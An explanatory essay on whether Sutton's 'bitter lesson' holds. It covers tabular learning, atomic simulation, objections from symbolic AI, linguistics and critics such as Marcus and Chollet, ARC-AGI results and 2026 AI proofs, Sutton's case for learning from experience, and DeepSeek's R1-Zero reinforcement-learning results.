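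In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 tabular datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The tree-based models performed better, even after extensive tuning of both. To find out why, the researchers applied a random rotation to the data, which made each new column a blend of the old ones. The neural networks then did better than the trees. Trees exploit the fact that columns such as age and income are meaningful on their own, whereas a standard network treats blends much like the original columns. That symmetry doesn't help the network here because tabular data lacks it.

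Pretraining has since changed the result. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a Transformer trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a new table as input, much as GPT-3 takes examples in a prompt, and predicts the missing answers without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods after four hours of tuning. Its developers reported in November 2025 that version 2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular tree program, on every classification dataset of that size and on 87% of larger ones with up to 100,000 rows. That comparison favours TabPFN because XGBoost was on its default settings, but version 2.5 also beat tuned trees on a public leaderboard. Trees remain a strong choice for tables with millions of rows, which are too big for TabPFN to process at once.

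Sutton and Brooks could both cite this case as support. A general learner with a lot of pretraining overtook a method that had led for years. But people wrote the program that generates the artificial tables used in pretraining, and they built in their assumptions about how causes produce the patterns in real data. Surprisingly, the network first outperformed the older method on small tables, where built-in assumptions should help most. It could do so because it had already learned such assumptions in pretraining.

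### Exceptions or curves that have not crossed

In the invented example of crossing curves, the hand-built system lost because its mistakes kept its error from falling below a certain level. An exact symmetry contains no mistake, so it sets no such limit, however much data is added. A general learner can then win only if it takes less compute to run or is easier to train. Rotational symmetry in atomic simulation is therefore the best candidate for a lasting exception, although Kreiman and colleagues' Transformer shows that training with less compute may be enough for a general learner to win.

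Other built-in knowledge is only approximate. Many atomic models, for example, assume that only nearby atoms matter, which saves a great deal of computation. Creed and colleagues describe models of this kind that predict a liquid accurately but fail on its vapour, where distant forces matter more. If a network cannot receive information from distant atoms, more training data will not make up for it. On Sutton's argument, this is the kind of structure that more general methods should overtake.

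Built-in structure also helps when errors have serious consequences. Simulating atoms for a billionth of a second, in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second, takes a million force predictions in a row. Many networks without built-in physics predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so the simulated atoms can gain energy that has no physical source. Small errors of this kind can ruin a long simulation even if the average error is low. Creed and colleagues therefore favour models that conserve energy by design where physical consistency is essential, though an unconstrained network, which needs less compute, can do the early part of the training.

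Built-in structure also helps when data and compute are limited, but people can put their knowledge into the choice of data instead of the network. Creed and colleagues cite a carefully selected set of 400,000 atomic structures. Models trained on it performed as well as, or better than, models trained on a set 250 times larger. This supports Brooks's claim that human ingenuity moves to another part of the process, and it challenges the reading of the bitter lesson as a promise that more data will be enough.

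*Epistemic Compression* (2026) goes further and proposes an "Efficient Lesson" in which simple methods based on domain knowledge beat raw compute wherever conditions keep changing. Forecasts of record-breaking weather support the claim about domain knowledge but not the claim about simplicity, since ECMWF's physics-based model is among the most complex programs in science.

Methods with less built-in structure have overtaken those with more in everyday weather forecasting and on small tables. They also did so for images, but the two kinds of method then performed about equally. Proteins are a mixed case, because designers removed the built-in geometry with little loss of performance but still rely on evolutionary data. The outcome for extreme weather is still uncertain. A learned model might catch up by training on simulated storms more violent than any on record, but a physics-based model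 would have to generate those simulations.

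## Objections from symbolic AI, linguistics and cognitive science, and how they fared

Built-in structure that describes the outside world helps in atomic simulation and weather forecasting. An older group of critics argued that general learners lack another kind of structure: the rules, grammar and concepts that organize thought. Most of their objections imply predictions, and researchers have since tested many of these on networks far larger than the critics had in mind.

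### Small networks and toy problems

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made the earliest of these arguments in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A single unit of the kind in Rosenblatt's perceptron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It cannot learn to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on and not otherwise. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t must be at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is on, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must both exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

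A middle layer of units solves this problem, and by 1986 researchers had a practical way to train one. Minsky and Papert replied in an expanded edition in 1988 that success on a small problem is poor evidence about a large one, because training time or the size of the weights may grow enormously. A 1986 network illustrates their worry. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained it to detect whether a row of six bits was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. Its solution used weights in the ratio 1:2:4, so that no two different halves of a row gave the same total. For 64 bits, the same solution would need its largest weight to be about two billion times its smallest.

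Networks succeeded as problems grew in vision, speech and language, so the worry was not right in general. One likely reason is that a partial solution helps with these problems but not with parity (whether the number of ones is odd) or symmetry. An ear is some evidence of a cat, but knowing 63 of 64 bits gives a learner no clue to the parity of all 64.

The critics' objection about parity itself had some merit. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn proved that a Transformer of fixed size cannot stay both confident and correct about parity as strings get longer, for much the same reason that it miscopies a long string with one changed bit. A model that writes out a running count avoids this limit because it handles one bit at a time.

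### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a deeper objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if the mind applies rules to symbols, because the same rule for "x loves y" covers both sentences. A designer could build a network that handles both, but could just as easily build one that handles only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that networks do not guarantee systematicity, and that any that did would just be a new way of building a symbol system.

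This suggests that trained networks will handle new combinations that resemble old ones but fail when only a rule would help. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands in a miniature language. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) gives the example "jump after walk left twice", for which the correct output is turn left, walk, turn left, walk, jump.

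In the hardest test, the network saw "jump" only by itself in training, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. It then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks were about 100% accurate when researchers split the commands at random between training and testing, but only 12.5% accurate on the "jump" test. According to *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the network failed because it never learned to represent "jump" as similar to the verbs it knew. That follow-up study tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, and they still failed.

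SCAN was an imperfect test. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (*Jump to better conclusions*, 2018) reversed the task, making networks recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other. But the failure was real, and it was what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

Lake and Baroni overcame much of it themselves. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they trained an ordinary Transformer on 100,000 small artificial languages, each with a few worked examples and some new commands to interpret. No fixed vocabulary worked for all of the languages, so the network had to learn how to pick up a new one. It then interpreted invented words about as systematically as people did (roughly 80% of answers followed the rules in both cases) and made similar mistakes. It got less than 1% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong, but it failed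 completely when the right answer was longer than any in its training.

Large language models succeeded without that special training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a version of GPT-3 just 14 worked examples and a prompt that had it break each command into parts. It solved at least 99% of SCAN, including the test with longer answers. With ordinary step-by-step prompting it solved only 16% of that test, so the model had the ability but needed the right prompt to use it.

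Other gaps in systematicity lasted longer. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name the parent when given the celebrity 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. It could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the weakness was in retrieving what it had learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still argue that nothing in the network's design guaranteed that a fact learned in one direction could be recalled in the other. But their argument failed as a forecast that networks would remain unable to combine familiar parts in new ways.

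### Chomsky and the evidence that children get

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children learn grammar from too little evidence for a general learner to succeed, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. English questions are his standard example. A child who hears "The boy is happy" and "Is the boy happy?" might conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. Applied to "The boy who is smiling is happy", that rule gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and children seem to know it even though they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler one.

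His argument implies that a learner without built-in grammar should fail on a child's amount of language. The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, come close to testing this directly. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly what a child hears by the age of 13, and GPT-3 trained on over 2,000 times as much. In one test, models have to pick the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The cats near the door are hungry" and "The cats near the door is hungry". The 2023 winner, from the University of Oslo, got about 85% of the pairs right, compared with about 89% for individual people. Across all the tests, the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

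This is strong evidence that a general learner can extract most of English grammar from 100 million words. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, because the text included books and Wikipedia, and some entrants trained on it hundreds of times. In the second contest, the organizers found that models with more training compute did better on the same amount of text. Compute can therefore make up for some missing data, which poses a difficulty for Chomsky's position and helps the case for scale.

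A narrower experiment favoured Chomsky. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks only on adults' speech to children, then tested them on questions like the one about the smiling boy. The networks predicted the speech well, but their answers fitted the simple "first *is*" rule better than the correct one.

Chomsky also claims that language models would learn "impossible" languages, which no human community could speak, as readily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 separately on English and on altered forms of it. Some of these shuffled the words randomly, and others followed rules that involve counting, such as placing a verb's ending four words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered forms.

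*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hardest of these languages were simply more complex or more random. Any learner struggles to predict shuffled words, so the fair comparison is between English and the languages with counting rules. GPT-2's preference for English was much smaller in that comparison.

Later work extended the test to other languages and got mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 generally learned real languages better than impossible ones but did not separate the two completely, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) is more negative, reporting that models learned each real language tested much as they learned its impossible variants.

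The disagreement may come partly from the type of network tested. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares how well GPT-2 and an older recurrent network learn English with its sentences reversed and English in which negation depends on whether the number of words is odd or even. On a small dataset, GPT-2's loss on these altered versions was about twice its loss on normal English, while the recurrent network learned all versions about equally well. An often-cited 2020 study that supported Chomsky also used recurrent networks.

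Chomsky's claim, taken literally, is therefore false for Transformers, at least in English. They have what Wilson would call a soft bias towards natural languages, but nothing like a prohibition on unnatural ones. These experiments used small models, so they don't show whether the preference grows or shrinks with scale.

### Marcus on reliability and symbols

Gary Marcus has made the most public case against the scaling hypothesis. He argues that a network trained to predict likely text has no explicit store of facts to check its output against, and no variables to which it can apply a rule without exception. He expects more data to make its errors rarer, but not to eliminate them in unusual cases. He therefore favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit symbols such as code, logic or databases. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call such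 hybrids the most promising path to robust reasoning.

GPT-3 was unreliable in just the way he describes. In the comments on nostalgebraist's 2021 essay, janus reported that it sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation but had no examples. A model with a general sorting rule should not depend so much on the style of the request, and nostalgebraist took the results as a sign that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure and was averaging compressed memories of programming tutorials.

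Marcus has also made predictions with dates attached, which allow a fairer judgement than his essay titles do. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Nearly three years later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus described the earlier essay's key claim as one about the *pure* scaling of language models.

| Made | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
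|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still invent facts and make foolish errors | Correct |
| Start of 2025 | No artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 | Correct |
| Start of 2025 | No system will manage more than four of ten hard tasks in 2025 | Correct, by his count |
| For 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |
| For 2026 | Humanoid household robots will be mostly demonstrations | Correct so far |

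Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Most of them forecast that something would not happen within a year, and such forecasts are usually right. In the same review he wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns, and noted that Sutskever and Sutton now had concerns too. That judgement has held up less well than his predictions, because Cotra and Denain found that pretraining loss began falling faster within months, though better algorithms may explain much of the acceleration.

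The ten tasks come from a bet Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. At least two now look close: learning almost any new video game within hours, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

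Marcus's best argument today is that the leading systems use symbolic tools. They write and run code, search databases and use proof checkers. In July 2025, xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored about 25% on a set of very hard exam questions without tools and 39% with them. Marcus made the argument that month in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, and he cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as another example in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*.

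Marcus does seem right that symbols are useful and that a bare network is not the best system. But in some hybrids, designers write the rules and decide when the system applies them, as Lenat did in Cyc, while in others a trained network decides when to write a program and what the program should do. The second kind fits Sutton's advice fairly well, because the network finds the content and people supply only a general tool. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, in 2026, the model wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a shorthand it had developed. Marcus found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. The result vindicates his view that good reasoners use symbols, but it counts against the idea that people have to build the symbols in.

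The word "pure" also makes his central claim hard to test, because no leading developer now relies on pretraining alone. A critic can attribute every success to the methods added to pretraining, and a supporter of scaling can describe all of those methods as already known.

### Chollet and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras while at Google, has a different complaint. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula rates each skill by

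difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages the result over many tasks. Two chess players of equal strength would score very differently if one had played a thousand games and the other a billion.

On this view, a language model should do well on anything that resembles its training data and badly on simple puzzles that are new to it. Chollet designed such puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. Solvers need no prior knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

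His prediction held for several years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, which took far more investment, scored 5% in 2024. That June, Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI" by five to ten years (revisited in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He blamed the company for ending open publication of frontier research and for drawing attention away from other approaches. Six months later, OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computation.

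ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier models | Under 1% |
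| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different test setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap between the two scores as a reason to discount the higher one. But a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so the adapted score seems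 the better measure of what the model can learn, and the standard score shows how much the model depends on its memory.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. In the standard setup, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also lowered the cost of the test from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because the model wasted fewer moves.

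These results refute the forecast that systems based on language models would stay poor at novel puzzles, but not Chollet's definition. His formula counts all of a system's experience, and before playing the games, Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read. The results also do not show that larger pretraining runs would have been enough, since scores hardly moved until developers added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

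Small systems have improved quickly too. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, whose entries must run offline on limited hardware, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, and reached 32% on the contest's own puzzles when combined with the previous year's best neural entry. This supports Marcus's claim that symbolic and neural approaches complement each other, though the winning systems did far better.

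### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the sceptics' objections because a proof requires long chains of exact reasoning, in which one mistake ruins the result. De Toffoli and Duede list the year's main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI produced a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it produced hundreds more results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

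Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. Whatever happens inside the network, it can take part in reasoning that is new, extremely long and correct, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine familiar text.

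Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputes its implications. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that AI could have done it alone. The system also relied on Lean and Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, which people wrote over many years. Few other fields can check answers automatically, and in 2024 Marcus had predicted that such methods would help mathematics more than other subjects. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was impressive but led to little elsewhere.

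His point about human guidance applies to the Riemann hypothesis more than to the year as a whole. Torres notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and draft documents. His point about checking is stronger. Mathlib is a large body of hand-built knowledge, and unlike Cyc it has succeeded, partly because mathematicians can state completely what they know. It is still unclear whether comparable progress will come in subjects without proof checkers, and Amodei has the same doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify.

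### Objections that higher scores cannot answer

Some of the critics' claims were about how people or machines think, not how well AI would perform. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Chomsky wanted to explain the human mind, and a system can match human performance without working as the mind does. For example, no known human language places a verb's ending by counting words. A theory of language should explain why such rules are absent, and a system that learns one with only slightly more difficulty than a rule found in real languages does not explain this. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise argues that AI does not think or reason as people do, which could be true even if AI outperformed people on every test.

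De Toffoli and Duede make a similar argument about mathematics. They hold that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, which the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not yet allow. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. This objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and sets no limit on which theorems larger models can prove.

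The objection about data is firmer, and it has held up best. A model trained on ten trillion words has had about 100,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old. Lake and Baroni suspected that networks needed so much data because they were not systematic, whereas a person who learns the adjective "daxy" can use it at once in any sentence. Networks have since become much more systematic. By 2020, Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could usually use an invented word in a sensible sentence after one definition. Yet training sets kept growing, so a lack of systematicity cannot be the whole explanation. The BabyLM results suggest that models need far less text to learn grammar than to learn everything else, so most of the extra text may go toward knowledge of the world, which children also get by seeing, touching and acting.

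## Whether language models trained on human text follow the bitter lesson

Language models are hard to classify under the bitter lesson because they need so much human text. They are general learners, since the same training procedure works for law, chemistry or French and gives better results with more compute. But people wrote nearly everything the models learn from, so pretraining also puts an enormous amount of human knowledge into them. If their generality matters more, the bitter lesson predicts that language models will keep outperforming other systems. If their dependence on human knowledge matters more, it predicts that they will level off when the text runs out, and then be overtaken by systems that don't need it.

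Most developers assume that language models follow the bitter lesson. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that researchers at leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation, and take it for granted that language models are. Sutton is less sure. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example, because they made it possible to use far more computation than before but depend on a finite internet.

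Sutton's 2019 essay doesn't settle whether these models follow the bitter lesson. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A pretrained model contains human discoveries, so the dispute is over whether it can also make its own.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton's main objection is that a language model has no goal. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton answered that the prediction changes nothing in the world, since the next token in the training text is the same whatever the model guesses. A chess move has consequences, and winning or losing shows whether it was good. Without a goal, he argued, no reply is right or wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that text supplies useful prior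 knowledge. In his view, prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and a learner needs some truth to check it against.

This objection applies to pretraining more than to a finished model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems gives a model a goal and a way to check its answers, and Patel pointed out that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that these models can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics differs from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions rather than compute them from known rules.

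He also argues that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel replied that a model will readily predict how a user might respond. Sutton said that such a prediction is only an answer to a question, because the model does not adjust when the user responds differently. The distinction is real but less sharp than he makes it, because much writing records what happened. A model that predicts chemistry reports well must capture what sodium does in water. But it learns this second-hand, and it cannot detect an error that all the writers share.

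Another premise is that language models do not learn in use. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so whatever it picks up in a conversation lasts only as long as the text stays in its context or notes. A new employee becomes useful largely by learning what the clients like and how the company works, and no training set could contain all of that. This premise connects most directly to the bitter lesson because, as Patel (2025) summarizes it in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, most of the compute spent on a language model goes into running it, and the model learns nothing during that time.

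The last premise is Sutton's historical claim, made to Patel, that starting with human knowledge and then switching to scalable methods "has always turned out to be bad" in practice. "Always" is too strong, because AlphaGo learned from human games and beat Lee Sedol before AlphaGo Zero existed, and Stockfish's first neural networks learned from the handcrafted evaluation that they replaced. The human contribution later shrank in both cases, as Sutton would expect, but it had been a useful starting point.

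### The era of experience and Oak Lab

Sutton set out his alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. They argue that imitation can make a system competent in many fields but probably cannot make it better than people in the most important ones. Existing text does not contain new theorems or technologies, and developers have used, or will soon use, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. They think the next source of data has to improve as the agent does, and that only the agent's own experience will do so. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

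They describe a health assistant that, unlike a chatbot, would follow one person for months using data from a watch or other wearable device. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Developers now often ask an expert to judge advice before anyone has followed it, so a good idea that the expert underrates isn't rewarded. Human opinions are still useful if they report consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake gives a better signal than someone who has only read the recipe. A neural network would select the measurements that matter for the user's goal and adjust that selection over time based on the user's satisfaction.

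Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That now looks premature, because Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026, although changes in the data may partly explain it.

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round (*Era of Experience*, 2026, a blog post about his plans). Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. In 2025 Silver and Sutton thought existing technology was a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms, but Oak Lab's founders think the algorithms needed for continual learning are still missing.

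Oak Lab starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, and the agent must keep revising it. If this is right, no training set, however large, can replace learning during use.

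For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate with programs or other models, "a big mistake". He argues that any program that generates a world will generate a small one. Javed asked Sequoia Capital's interviewers who would produce the data if all the laboratories' engineers went on holiday. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation with synthetic data, he said, experts would first have to work out what data it needed, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. The interviewers objected that several self-driving companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to repair those simulators whenever they failed to match real roads. He does not object to simulators that agents learn for themselves.

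Learning during use is difficult because new lessons can overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a parameter has settled at 1 after millions of examples, and one unusual example calls for a value of 3. If each update moves a parameter halfway to its target, the parameter jumps to 2, and everything that relied on the old value suffers. If each update covers only a hundredth of the distance, the parameter moves to 1.02, but the network is slow to learn anything new. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton's summary of a talk, published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), proposes giving each parameter its own step size, which the network learns. Parameters that many skills share could then stay nearly still while others move quickly. A related method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random parameters because ordinary training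 uses up the variety the network started with.

Sutton hopes to combine these methods within a couple of years, so for now the alternative to language models is mostly a research plan. Javed's position is milder than Sutton's. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that his big disagreement is with stopping the learning afterwards. He thinks someone could use Oak Lab's algorithms to train a language model from scratch. He accepts the code editor Cursor's autocomplete model as a limited example of continual learning, since its parameters change in response to use. But it learns from large batches of many users' data, so one person can't teach it something specific.

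### Text as a starting point

Patel accepts much of this criticism but not the conclusion. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. Coal and oil will run out, but no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, text might be a limited resource that AI needs before it can learn from experience. AlphaGo was superhuman even though it was first trained on human games, so human data need not do harm, even if it stops helping at a large enough scale.

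Patel also denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are different in kind. He describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token. The comparison leaves out Sutton's point that the model's prediction has no effect on what comes next. Patel's better argument is practical. Models first trained on text can go on to learn from real tests of success, such as whether a program works, and nobody knows how to train a model for such tasks from scratch.

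A network with random parameters that chooses among 100,000 tokens will produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average, so in practice it would never receive a reward to learn from. Karpathy saw a version of this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an early agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He told Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, that the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

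Sutton's examples of learning from scratch are often animals, and he told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, an ability he attributes to evolution because the zebra could not have learned it by twitching its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet, so he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He calls the resulting models ghosts rather than animals, since they are imperfect imitations of the people who wrote that text.

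Patel mostly sides with Karpathy, but he raised a good objection to the analogy. The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Its three billion letters hold two bits each, which comes to about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore seems to provide a way of learning more than it provides knowledge, which is close to what Sutton wants people to build in. Karpathy answered that pretraining provides both, because a model absorbs facts and also develops general procedures, such as learning from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts may even hold models back, and would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

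Karpathy calls language models "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with much of what came before, but he does not claim that they satisfy the lesson in full. People wrote the pretraining text, selected the fine-tuning examples and adjusted the mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. He treats the lesson as an ideal that real systems may never reach.

### Reinforcement learning without worked solutions

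The clearest test of how much human guidance a model needs after pretraining came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper describing a model called R1-Zero. Developers had usually trained a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step and rewarded the model only for a correct final answer and for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Programs checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran code against test cases.

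For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training made each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r is the answer's own reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward is simply 1 or 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the question. Over 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

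The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

DeepSeek found R1-Zero's output hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, the company trained the same base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, then did further rounds of both. The middle column gives scores for an intermediate version.

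| Test | R1-Zero | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 25.6% | 53.3% |

The first three rows fit Sutton's view that human examples can hold a system back. DeepSeek similarly argues that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. But the examples may not account for the whole difference, because DeepSeek also rewarded the second version for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance. The last two rows show that the examples and later training served to make the model follow people's instructions, which R1-Zero was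 not rewarded for doing.

R1-Zero also supports Patel, because it started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that these included a lot of mathematical reasoning, and probably some answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward from the start.

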